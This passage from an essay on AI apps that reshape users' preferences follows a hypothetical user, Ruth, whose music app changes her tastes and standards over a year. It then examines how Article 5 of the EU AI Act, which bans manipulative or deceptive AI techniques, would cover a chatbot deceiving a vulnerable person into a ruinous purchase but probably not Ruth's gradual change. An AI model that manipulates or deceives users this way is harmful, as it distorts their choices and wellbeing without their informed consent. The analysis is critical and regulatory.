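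So the proposal moves part of the problem to the process of agreeing on norms. That is still progress, because people have more chance to notice that their preferences are being changed in a public negotiation than in a private feed. Parents who disagree about what an app may do to their children can argue, compare the app with human teachers and look back at what they accepted ten years ago. Ruth uses her app alone, so nobody contradicts her after a year in which it has changed both her tastes and her standards.

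### The EU AI Act

European law already sets one such norm, though a narrow one. Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if they materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. Because the effect is enough, a company can break the rule without intending to manipulate anyone. The technique must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The European Commission's guidelines, first published in February 2025, distinguish these techniques from lawful persuasion and count physical, psychological and financial harm. The ban could cover a chatbot that deceives a vulnerable person into a ruinous purchase. It would probably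 not cover an app that replaced Ruth's ambition with a fondness for easy tunes over a year. She might make no identifiable bad decision, and she would struggle to show significant harm when she said she was delighted with her playing.
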